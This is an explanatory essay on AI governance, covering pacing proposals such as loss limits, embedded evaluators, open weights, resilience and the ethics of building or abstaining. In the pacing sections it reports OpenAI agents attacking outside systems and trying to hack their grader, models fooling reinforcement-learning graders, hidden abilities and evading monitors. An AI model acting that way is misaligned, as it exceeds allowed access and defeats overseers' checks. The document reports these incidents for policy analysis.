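In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom wrote that people probably can't prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential, but can influence how fast different technologies develop and therefore which comes first. He recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them, an approach he called differential technological development. In biology, he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors and protective gear to come before new means of biological warfare. This doesn't require permanently stopping any technology, so it could help even if technological determinists are right about what people will eventually build.

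Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Technology Development*, turned the idea into a principle for governments and other funders. They distinguish three ways one technology can lower the risk from another. A safety technology, such as a reliable method of stopping a model from deceiving its users, makes the risky technology itself less harmful. A defensive technology, such as a vaccine, limits the damage. A substitute, such as solar power in place of coal, provides similar benefits with less risk.

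Some defenses against AI misuse have arrived early. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. In the final in August 2025, the systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Each task cost about $152 on average, and the finalists agreed to release their systems for anyone to use.

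Another example concerns the software that DNA manufacturers use to check orders for dangerous sequences. Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere used AI to redesign toxins and other harmful proteins on a computer, and found that many of the new versions got past the software. They worked with the software's makers on updates before publishing *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025). The updated software caught an average of 97% of the designs most likely to work.

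Both projects depended on tools for finding software flaws, and attackers could use the same tools. A fix has to reach every user, because an attacker needs only one computer without the update. GLM-5.3 exploited that gap when it turned Firefox's security fixes into attacks. Training a general model improves its attack and defense skills together, so its developer can't simply train the defensive skills first. But the developer can let people who maintain important software use the model some months before everyone else.

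Choosing what kind of AI to build raises a similar problem. Many current models reason in ordinary language before they answer, and a monitor can check this reasoning for signs of misbehavior. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, warned that some changes to training or design could make the reasoning unreadable, and asked developers to consider this risk before making such changes. A large customer or a regulator could insist on readable reasoning. But if models worked much better without it, a company that gave it up would take customers from those that kept it.

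### From a request to a proposed limit

In 2026, AI companies' arguments about steering development were mostly about pace. In July, employees of frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that gathered 1,386 signatures. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask for a slowdown. They argued that competition stops each company and country from slowing down alone, and that nobody has the means to slow the whole field.

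Amodei, Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, all signed, so some of the people leading frontier research were asking for a way to restrain it. One signatory commented that the effort must be international and that a bad version could make matters worse. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing the tools before the government got involved.

In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for AI development to slow down. He was concerned that AI had started to speed up the building of its successors. He also cited an incident in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked for these attacks, which had nothing to do with the agents' task. The agents also tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but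 Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a more capable group with similar faults could take over computers across the entire internet.

In 2023 he thought a pause made little sense, because models then couldn't deceive people or act on their own well enough to be worth studying. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Now he thinks researchers could greatly reduce the danger if they had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels. He believes that q, the chance in the two-period model of waiting that a delay reveals the danger, has risen a lot. That seems right, since developers now have misbehaving agents to examine.

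Amodei proposed three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access much like that of its employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, because some agreements between competitors are legally difficult.
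3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step, embedded evaluators, without waiting for others. This step matters because the other two depend on promises that outsiders currently can't check. If a company says it has paused a training run, an evaluator who works in the building and can see what its chips are doing has a much better chance than an outsider of finding out whether this is true.

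Amodei models embedded evaluators on banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks. Their record is mixed. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned a review of its own work, which found that its supervisors had often deferred too much to the banks. AI evaluators could have the same problem, especially if a company can end their access or decide what they publish.

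On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories accepted something like Amodei's first step in principle, but no law obliges them to carry it out.

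Pachocki (2026) made the first proposal for a measurable limit on November 22, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argued that companies should use pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress, and published OpenAI's own figures even though they would help competitors judge its progress. He proposed common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would promise not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), he later told an interviewer, "We must establish a stopping point."

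### What a limit on loss would catch

To calculate loss, researchers give a model text that it didn't see in training and record the probability p it gave to each token that came next. For N tokens the loss is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A model that was always certain and right would have a loss of zero. One that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss. In this example it is 2, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

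OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability assigned to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the mathematics model, and would be about 50% in the range Pachocki gives.

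These differences are large compared with how slowly OpenAI's loss used to change. Cotra and Denain estimate that it fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one, so companies that wanted to agree on a limit at 0.70 would have little time to do so.

Kaplan replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and describing three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. He supports shared measures for pacing, but points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the examples below from his post. They combine OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of a common capability index.

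| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either but scores 12 points below o3. A rule barring models with a loss below 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also improved with almost no change in loss, scoring 130, 133 and 140.

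Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". A model can earn high grades in that stage by fooling the grader. A limit meant to slow AI could therefore lead companies to build a more dangerous kind. Lorica notes in his summary of the exchange that companies could also use the time to look for better training methods.

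These are good objections to a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed loss "and other measurements". He had also acknowledged that loss misses advances outside pretraining, that companies' figures are hard to compare, that loss doesn't translate directly into tests that companies could act on, and that nobody knows how low it can go. Kaplan's examples come from a period when OpenAI's loss barely changed. In 2026 it fell quickly, so loss may now be a better measure of what is driving progress than it was when OpenAI trained o3.

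Comparing companies' models by their loss is difficult partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model gives each of two short tokens a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.69 per token. If another company's model treats the pair as a single token, the same prediction has a probability of one quarter and a loss of 1.39. The second model's loss per token is twice as high, although both models predict the text equally well. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring loss per character and testing every company's model on the same text.

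In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, the forecasters Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think an independent group could prepare such a test fairly easily. They worry more about cheating. A company could train an excellent model that gives the letter Z no probability at all. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single Z in the test would make the model's loss infinite, and the model would satisfy any limit. Auditors would notice this trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little more to reveal abilities the company had hidden.

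Larsen and colleagues also worry about overhang, which is progress that builds up behind a limit. Suppose companies hold their models at one level for a year but keep improving their methods. If they then catch up to the old trend within six months, they make 18 months of progress in six, three times the usual speed. Researchers would gain a year to study weaker models but then face much faster change. Someone could also steal the unused methods or leak them to a company outside the agreement.

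Overhang is a problem for almost every way of slowing AI. A company that moves its chips to safety work can move them back, and one that delays a product still has the model. Larsen and colleagues would still accept Pachocki's limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because it would gain some time and companies could add further limits later. They would prefer to restrict improvements in pretraining methods as well. Pachocki hasn't named anyone to judge compliance.

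Kaplan would replace a single limit on loss with three measures. The first is a score for the finished model, including what reinforcement learning added. The second is a direct test of whether the model can evade the systems that monitor it. The third is an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research, which METR tried to estimate for Anthropic. He also wants embedded evaluators to check the figures. These measures would be harder to evade than a limit on loss but also harder to apply, because people would have to agree on three thresholds and on tests that a model couldn't deliberately fail.

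### Which promises companies have kept

By early December, OpenAI and Anthropic had both published loss figures they would once have kept secret, but neither had agreed to a common limit. METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic was progress toward the evaluators Amodei promised, though the company's redactions show how much control it still has over what the public learns.

Anthropic had also put off its next pretraining run by six weeks, and it says it will extend the delay if its safety and security work falls short by January (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*). If the length of task that models can finish keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it grows by about 30% in six weeks. The delay is therefore modest, even ignoring that other companies are free to carry on and that Anthropic can still improve its existing models. Anthropic also requires a new frontier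 model to wait 14 days before helping with capabilities research. At the same rate, task length would grow by about 9% in that time, but the rule is too recent to judge.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote on November 30 that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". The Rupture Brief points out that they named no outside verifier. The pause may well have happened as they describe, but a rival deciding whether to slow down in return would have to rely on their word.

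Amodei now wants laws that would make some of this compulsory. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) lists risk assessments, mandatory testing by government agencies or organizations they license, and embedded evaluators. Amodei would also let the government block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. This would remove much of a careful company's disadvantage against its American rivals, because they would have to wait too.

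### The case for leaving the pace alone

Trump prefers to let the companies regulate themselves. He has vowed not to "stifle" a technology he expects to surpass the Industrial Revolution, and his AI adviser, David Sacks, said after the accord that companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). If China won't slow down, the main effect of limiting American companies could be that they lose their lead.

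Another reason to be reluctant to legislate is that the best available measure of danger keeps changing. A law built on Anthropic's original threshold of 10²⁶ operations would already need amending, while six companies can rewrite a one-page agreement in an afternoon, though they can also ignore it. According to Basu, the *New York Times* reported on the day they signed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models started hacking outside systems. Self-regulation relies on executives like these to act on future warnings.

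The White House hasn't ruled out stronger measures. The accord refers vaguely to future laws, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that officials were considering whether to make it binding. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

Many critics suspect Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that established companies often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors. A company with billions in revenue can afford auditors, lawyers and a secure data center, but a startup may not be able to. If the leading companies also help write the tests, they can choose ones their own models pass. In 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of this strategy. Amodei acknowledges the accusation in his September essay.

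The charge is stronger against some rules than others. A license that every developer must buy would protect Anthropic from small competitors. A limit on the most capable models would restrict Anthropic and its closest rivals first and give companies behind them time to catch up, which makes it an odd choice for a company that only wants to protect its lead. However, investors might value a slower race if it let the leading companies spend less on chips and still charge the same prices. Governments could reduce the danger of capture by exempting developers well below the frontier and by having someone other than the companies write and run the tests.

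### Who gets to use it

Whoever decides who may use a powerful model gains power over everyone else. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, made this central to his case against strict licensing in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). If AI becomes as powerful as its developers expect, he argued, restricting it to a few approved companies and governments would give them enormous control over everyone else. He thought regulators should address harmful uses and leave people free to develop and study models.

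Open weights have practical advantages too. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patients' records to another company, and the developer can't raise the price or cut off the hospital's access. Independent researchers can examine the weights and retrain the model, which they can't do through a chat window. People in poorer countries can adapt open-weight models to languages that American companies neglect. Thieves may also steal weights that a company keeps secret, and they would then have a model that the public's defenders lack.

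*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) recommended judging open models by their marginal risk, which is the harm people could do with an open model beyond what they could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. It found that many studies of misuse hadn't made that comparison. If a criminal could get the same help from a library book, withholding the model would hurt honest users without protecting anyone.

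The marginal risk of releasing an open model, meaning the danger it adds to what is already available, can grow with each generation. Newer models may be able to do things that published information can't, such as attack thousands of computers by themselves, and anyone who has an open model's weights can remove its safeguards. Publication is also permanent, so people should be surer before they release a model than before they withhold it. This favors delaying release over restricting it permanently. Open models are about four to eight months behind the best closed ones, which gives defenders roughly that long to prepare for each new ability. A developer could base the length of the delay on defenders' progress, and release models that add little danger immediately.

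### Resilience instead of limits

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that society usually has time to adapt while people learn to use AI, and they reject the idea that safety depends mainly on controlling who develops what. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society over decades. They distinguish between inventing better methods, building products with them and getting people to adopt those products. New methods may come quickly, but a hospital still has to test a product, train its staff and work out who is responsible for mistakes.

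Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a model can reliably prevent its own misuse. An employee and a thief may make identical requests for a polite email to a company's accountant. An email provider can often tell the difference because it can see the sender's address and millions of other messages. Narayanan and Kapoor would put much of the defense in services like this, outside the model. They point out that software developers have long used automated tools to find flaws before attackers do, and they expect AI to help defenders in the same way.

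Narayanan and Kapoor describe limits on the spread of AI as brittle. To keep dangerous capabilities in a few hands, governments would have to watch a growing number of developers, and one leak could defeat the whole effort. The limits would also leave fewer companies making models, so more of society would depend on the same ones and suffer from the same faults. To build resilience, which means preparing to absorb and recover from harm, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund defenses, protect whistleblowers, preserve competition (including open models) and require companies to report incidents. Most of these measures would be useful whether AI advances quickly or slowly.

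The events of 2026 support part of their argument. OpenAI's agents could do damage because they reached systems outside their test, so better barriers might have prevented the attacks even if the agents had behaved no better. But slow adoption by hospitals does little to protect them if an attacker can use a new model on the day of its release. Defenders may also need many months to repair old equipment in power stations and clinics. A slower pace at the frontier would then complement work on resilience by giving defenders more time.

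They conflict over harm from which nobody could recover. Narayanan and Kapoor think the arguments about such catastrophes are too speculative to justify drastic limits, which would do certain harm for an uncertain benefit. They also think that ordinary safeguards, such as restricting what an AI system may do and checking its work, can keep people in control of very capable systems. Someone who thinks human extinction has even a 5% chance will want something more, because resilience only works if some people survive. This disagreement about the size and source of the danger explains most of the disagreement about policy.

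### How much monitoring steering needs

Limiting the pace of AI development needs much of the same monitoring as halting it, although a limit seems milder because AI keeps improving. If companies agree not to train models to a loss below 0.70, inspectors have to know about every large training run, test each model on suitable text, check whether anyone has disguised its abilities, and track what reinforcement learning adds afterwards. If the agreement also covers training methods, as Larsen and colleagues would like, inspectors have to monitor research too.

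Inspectors enforcing a halt like the one Barnett of MIRI analyzed would also have to find chips and watch for forbidden research. But any training run above the compute limit would break the rules, so inspectors who found one wouldn't need to read its code or measure how capable the model was. In this respect a halt would be less intrusive than pacing, though it would cost the companies far more.

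Pacing's main advantage is that companies give up less than they would under a complete stop. A company that may still sell a better model next year has less reason to cheat than one that may never build another. A few American companies could also begin with imperfect checks, because if one cheated slightly, the others might lose only a few months of sales. Rival states that believed the next model could kill everyone would need much greater certainty that the others were complying, whether they had agreed to slow down or to stop.

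Funding defenses requires hardly any monitoring. A government can pay for better software or faster vaccine production without inspecting data centers, and it can do so even if its rivals refuse. Broad access to open models needs little monitoring before a release but may require more policing of misuse afterwards. Both approaches are milder than a halt, but they also do less to delay a dangerous model, so they can't replace a limit on pace if the danger is as great as Amodei fears.

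Pacing also leaves the clusters running and the research teams together. A company that abandoned an agreement could therefore start training a stronger model within days, using everything it had learned in the meantime. If a long halt had dispersed the teams and shut down the chips, the company would first have to restore both, which would give others more time to notice and respond.

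## Whether one company, country or person should build or stay out

Amodei's plan for pacing needs other companies and governments to join in. Until they do, each company has to decide for itself whether to keep building. Its engineers have to decide whether to work on the technology, its customers whether to buy it, and any government with the power to forbid the work whether to do so.

| Who abstains | What they decline | What they give up | What carries on anyway |
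|---|---|---|---|
| A user | Paying for AI or using it | Convenience, and perhaps jobs that require it | Nearly all of the company's business |
| A researcher | Work that makes frontier models stronger | High pay, early knowledge of new models, a say in how the company builds them | The project, with somebody else |
| A company | Training or selling frontier models | Revenue, investors, staff, models to study | Rivals' models |
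| A state | Building, permitting or buying frontier AI | Tax revenue, military uses, better public services | Other states' AI, and its effects abroad |

Staying out can also be partial. In a 2025 statement, Anthropic said it had stopped selling to companies under Chinese control and lost significant revenue as a result, while it kept building models for other customers.

### The case for building

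Anthropic has argued for years that a company worried about AI should build it. A passage from the company, quoted by the Hacker News commenter kouteiheika, calls this a bet: "if powerful AI is coming regardless", companies focused on safety had better be at the frontier. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) adds that safety research needs the strongest models. Some dangers may appear only in models close to human ability, and some safety methods, such as having models debate each other, don't work on small ones. The argument has three premises:

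1. Somebody will build advanced AI whatever this company does.
2. It is better for a careful company to build it than a careless one.
3. A company needs a place at the frontier to influence how others build it.

Anthropic acknowledges that research meant to make AI safer could also bring dangerous AI sooner. So even if all three premises are true, a careful company should join only if its care does more good than the extra competition does harm. Leaving aside its influence on others, joining lowers the risk by

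w(R − r) − a

where w is the chance that the careful company gets there first, R is the risk of catastrophe if a careless company does, r is the risk if the careful one does, and a is the risk that a faster race adds for everyone. As an invented example, let R be 20%, r be 10% and w be one in four. Joining then removes 2.5 percentage points of risk, and if the faster race adds three, the careful company has made things worse.

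### Whether the premises hold

The claim that somebody will build advanced AI anyway was weaker when today's companies started. A contributor to the forum discussion *OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, etc. should shut down* pointed out that the early labs pursued general AI in the 2010s, when most researchers avoided the subject and investors showed little interest. If a few believers drove the work, they might have delayed it by years by staying out. In 2026 many companies and at least two governments want advanced AI, so the claim is much stronger, though partly because of what those believers built.

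An extra competitor can speed up a race. Google was keeping a capable chatbot, LaMDA, from the public when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within ten weeks, Google announced a rival product. Anthropic had trained its first Claude model in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research, then released it in March 2023, once the gap between it and public models had narrowed. A company that stays slightly behind probably adds less pressure than one that shows everybody what customers will pay for, but Anthropic no longer stays behind.

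Nearly every builder has also believed that it was the careful one. These beliefs may have been sincere, but they can't all have been right. DeepMind's founders worried about AI safety before Google bought their company in 2014. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they didn't trust Google with AI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, presented his company xAI in 2023 as a safer alternative. Each company after DeepMind added another competitor to the race.

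A company can also be more careful than its rivals and still not careful enough. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, faced this problem when he took a job at Anthropic helping to design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) put the chance that advanced AI destroys humanity's future in double digits and wrote that no company, Anthropic included, had an adequate plan for superintelligence. He joined because he thought working there might be the best way for him to help the transition to advanced AI go well. He also thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, even counting its effect on the race, though he was less sure of this than he wanted to be. His decision didn't depend on Anthropic's overall effect, as long as his own work there did good.

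Carlsmith's new employer also offered him shares, which would lose value if the company ever dropped out of AI development. He accepted them for the time being and acknowledged the conflict of interest. An Anthropic employee replied that owning shares hardly affected their own decisions. Another commenter answered that people don't notice everything that influences them. That seems right, and it applies most to the executives who own the most shares.

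The evidence is mixed on whether a company gains influence by building frontier AI. Amodei says that Anthropic helped to pass AI transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, and that other companies have adopted positions it held first. The California law, SB 53, makes the largest developers publish their safety procedures. Amodei concedes that such measures are not enough. It is hard to tell how much of this influence required Anthropic to be a frontier developer. Anthropic was one of many organizations that had opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws when the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against it.

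Frontier companies get attention that others don't. Academics and skeptics had called for a slowdown for years, but Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a historic tipping point only once the industry's own scientists joined them. That attention doesn't give the companies control, though. Early in 2026, the Trump administration banned Anthropic's products from the federal government after a dispute over terms. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon, according to the blog post *Someone Else Will* (2026).

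### "If I don't, someone else will"

Governments use this argument too. In 2002 the British prime minister, Tony Blair, said that if Britain stopped its arms sales, someone else would supply the weapons (Butterflies and Wheels, *If I don't do it somebody else will*). In the classic discussion, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, the British philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) imagined a scientist who is offered a job improving chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this work, but knows that somebody equally good will take the job. Glover judged actions mainly by their consequences, so he couldn't simply reply that the work is wrong in itself.

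Glover dealt separately with the excuse that one person's share is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred bandits each steal a different villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit has done a hundredth of the damage. A $20 monthly subscription was about a thirty-millionth of Anthropic's annual revenue in 2025, when the company was earning at a rate of $7 billion a year. By Glover's reasoning, a user who cancels removes a tiny but real share of the support for whatever that money pays for.

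The scientist's excuse is harder to answer, because the harm is the same whoever does the work. Glover answered it mainly by pointing to the side effects of refusing. The scientist could do something useful instead. A refusal on principle might lower colleagues' opinion of such work, and someone who has refused can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Small effects can also reinforce themselves, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. Glover admitted that these effects don't settle every case. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other job might still have stronger reasons to accept than to refuse.

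Replacement is also rarely complete. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2014) gives the example of a charity doctor who saves ten lives a week. If the next applicant would have saved nine, the doctor's contribution is one life a week. The same reasoning applies to an engineer who leaves an AI company, and to a safety researcher who joins one, since the company would probably have hired another researcher. People who say that quitting changes nothing because someone else will fill the post should be equally modest about what they achieve by staying.

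Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, points out that the replacement has to come from somewhere. A researcher who fills the vacancy leaves another job, which somebody else then fills, and so on. If the replacement comes from a rival AI company, the rival loses a researcher. If the replacement would otherwise have worked on vaccines, vaccine work bears part of the loss. Where skilled people are scarce, the field as a whole loses some work even though the company fills the post.

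Replacing a researcher who leaves also takes time. Suppose a company has a thousand equally useful researchers and needs six months to replace one. It loses about four hours of progress when one leaves. If a hundred leave together, it loses 18 days, and probably more, because a hundred good replacements are harder to find than one.

Some people would refuse the job even if refusing changed nothing. Glover discusses the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn's line that the lie may come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Glover objects that other people may suffer so that one person can avoid taking part in a wrong. In *Complicity and Causality*, the legal philosopher Gardner (2007) supports those who refuse, arguing that we each have to justify our own actions, whatever others would have done. An arms dealer can defend his sales by saying they prevent sales by others only if he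 deals in arms for that reason, and nearly all arms dealers do it for the money.

Gardner's test gives different results for people who do the same job, depending on why they took it. An engineer who joined an AI company for the salary can't use "someone else will" as a defense. One who joined to keep a careless company from building advanced AI first can offer that defense, but then has to show that the harm prevented is greater than the harm done.

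### Ten companies and one mistake

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed how well-meaning actors can do harm just by deciding separately. Suppose that ten companies could each build a system that is in fact unsafe, and that each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If N is the number of companies and p is each one's chance of error, the chance that at least one builds it is

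1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

which comes to 65%. With five companies it is 41%, and with twenty it is 88%. To bring it down to 10% for ten companies, each would have to cut its own chance of error to about 1%. Nobody in this example is greedy or reckless. The most optimistic company decides for everyone, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that each actor allow for error in its own estimate before it acts. A company that wants to go ahead while all the others hold back should suspect that it has made the largest error. In one version of their model, each of four actors should act only if the benefit it expects is at least as large as the typical error in their estimates.

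The 65% figure assumes that companies make mistakes independently. AI companies read the same research and hire from each other, so they may well be right or wrong together, and the true figure would then be closer to 10%. Commercial pressure raises the figure because it makes every company more likely to err. The model also assumes that the result is the same whoever builds the system, which a company that considers itself unusually careful would deny. For that company, its rivals' hesitation is still evidence about the danger, but weaker evidence than in the model.

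With the same numbers, if one of the ten was certain to build but now stays out, the chance that somebody builds falls from 100% to 61%. Someone else will probably still build, but staying out has made a large difference. The difference is smaller if the others are nearly certain to build, which is closer to the situation in 2026.

The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act without everyone's consent. That is reasonable when others can undo a mistake, since progress often begins with someone most colleagues think is wrong. It is a poor rule for steps nobody can reverse, where Bostrom and colleagues say the unilateralist's curse is most severe.

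Rocket launches follow the opposite rule. Every station has to answer before a launch, and a single "no-go" stops it (*Who Can Say No?*, 2026). If ten controllers each had a 10% chance of objecting wrongly, they would hold up 65% of the good launches. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse and cite the UN Security Council veto as an example. But a rocket held back by mistake can fly next week, so the rule suits decisions where waiting does little harm and going ahead can't be undone. A company can't impose this rule on rivals, but it could adopt it for its own training runs. *Who Can Say No?* asks companies to state publicly who could stop a run and whether the decision would hold if competitors continued.

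### Slowing down alone

In a later essay, Carlsmith describes two ways a company can hold back on its own. It can "burn a lead", which means getting ahead and then using the advantage to work on safety, or it can drop out of the race and accept that it will fall behind.

A company that slows down until its lead is gone loses little, since it still finishes no later than its rivals. But a four-month lead allows a delay of at most four months, and the company may overestimate its lead because it can't see what others haven't released. If several companies race to get ahead so that they can be careful later, they may use up the time they hoped to gain.

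A company that drops out of the AI race can stay out as long as it wants. Carlsmith mentions several reasons to drop out. The company may refuse to be the one that destroys humanity, even if another company will. It may want to make the race somewhat less intense, or to act as it hopes everyone in its position would. It could also have its staff do safety research and give the results away. The companies still in the race would be as dangerous as before, except where they used that research, and the company that left would no longer have new frontier models to study.

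Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, was asked when he would stop if he ran an AI company. In an interview quoted in the discussion of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he said he would want no part of an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, his decision would depend on what stopping could accomplish. Announcing the decision to stop might shock governments into regulating, or competitors might dismiss it and carry on.

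It is sensible to decide based on whether stopping would work, but this gives a company an easy excuse to keep building. Executives who would lose a fortune by stopping have to predict whether it would work, and nobody can prove them wrong if they never try. A company could reduce this problem by writing down in advance what evidence would make it stop and by letting people who own no shares in it decide.

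### Models kept back and researchers who left

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the largest version for fear of misuse. That August two graduate students published their own copy. OpenAI released the original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Withholding the model delayed public access by nine months at most, and the model turned out to be fairly harmless.

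Anthropic had better reason for caution in April 2026 with Claude Mythos, which had found security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades. It gave the model only to selected organizations, so they could fix their software. Two months later it launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. By October, GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, was turning Firefox's security patches into working attacks. So defenders had a useful but short head start of perhaps half a year. Axios reports that the Mythos announcement also alarmed the Trump administration, which then took a larger part in decisions about releases. This is some evidence for the more hopeful of Karnofsky's two outcomes.

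Altman said that OpenAI had to pause its training after the attacks by its agents that summer. OpenAI stayed among the leading companies, so a company can evidently pause briefly without falling far behind. The pause did not lead the other companies to stop.

Resignations have rarely stopped a project either. The physicist Joseph Rotblat helped start Britain's work on the atomic bomb because he feared a German one. He left the Manhattan Project after deciding he had overestimated the German threat, and his colleagues finished the bomb without him. But he later helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control, and he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the Pugwash organization.

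Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers, and newspapers around the world reported his warnings. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI, where they had led a team working on how to control superintelligence, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said publicly that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. He then joined Anthropic, while Sutskever founded a company to build superintelligence safely.

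Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that April, refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. After journalists reported on these agreements, OpenAI said it would not enforce them. His refusal therefore helped everyone who left later, and it worked because others could see how much he was willing to give up. None of these departures noticeably slowed OpenAI or Google, and one of them created another competitor.

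### Countries without a frontier company

Most countries have no company that could build a frontier model, so they give up nothing by deciding not to build one. Their choice is mostly about which AI to use and where.

Countries that stay out can still refuse particular uses. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. ChatGPT returned four weeks later with clearer privacy notices and a check on users' ages. Italy won these changes because OpenAI wanted its Italian customers back. Regulators of a larger market can demand more, and since August 2025 the European Union has required developers of the most powerful models sold there to assess and reduce serious risks. But developers can also withhold their models, as Meta did with some of its Llama models in the EU in 2024, citing unpredictable rules.

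A country that depends on closed models can lose access if the seller or the seller's government objects, as Chinese-controlled companies did when Anthropic cut them off. Open-weight models reduce this dependence, but they are slightly behind the best models. A country can also build a modest model of its own. In 2025 Switzerland's federal institutes of technology released Apertus, trained on a public supercomputer. It was well behind the frontier, but the Swiss can inspect all of it and keep it running.

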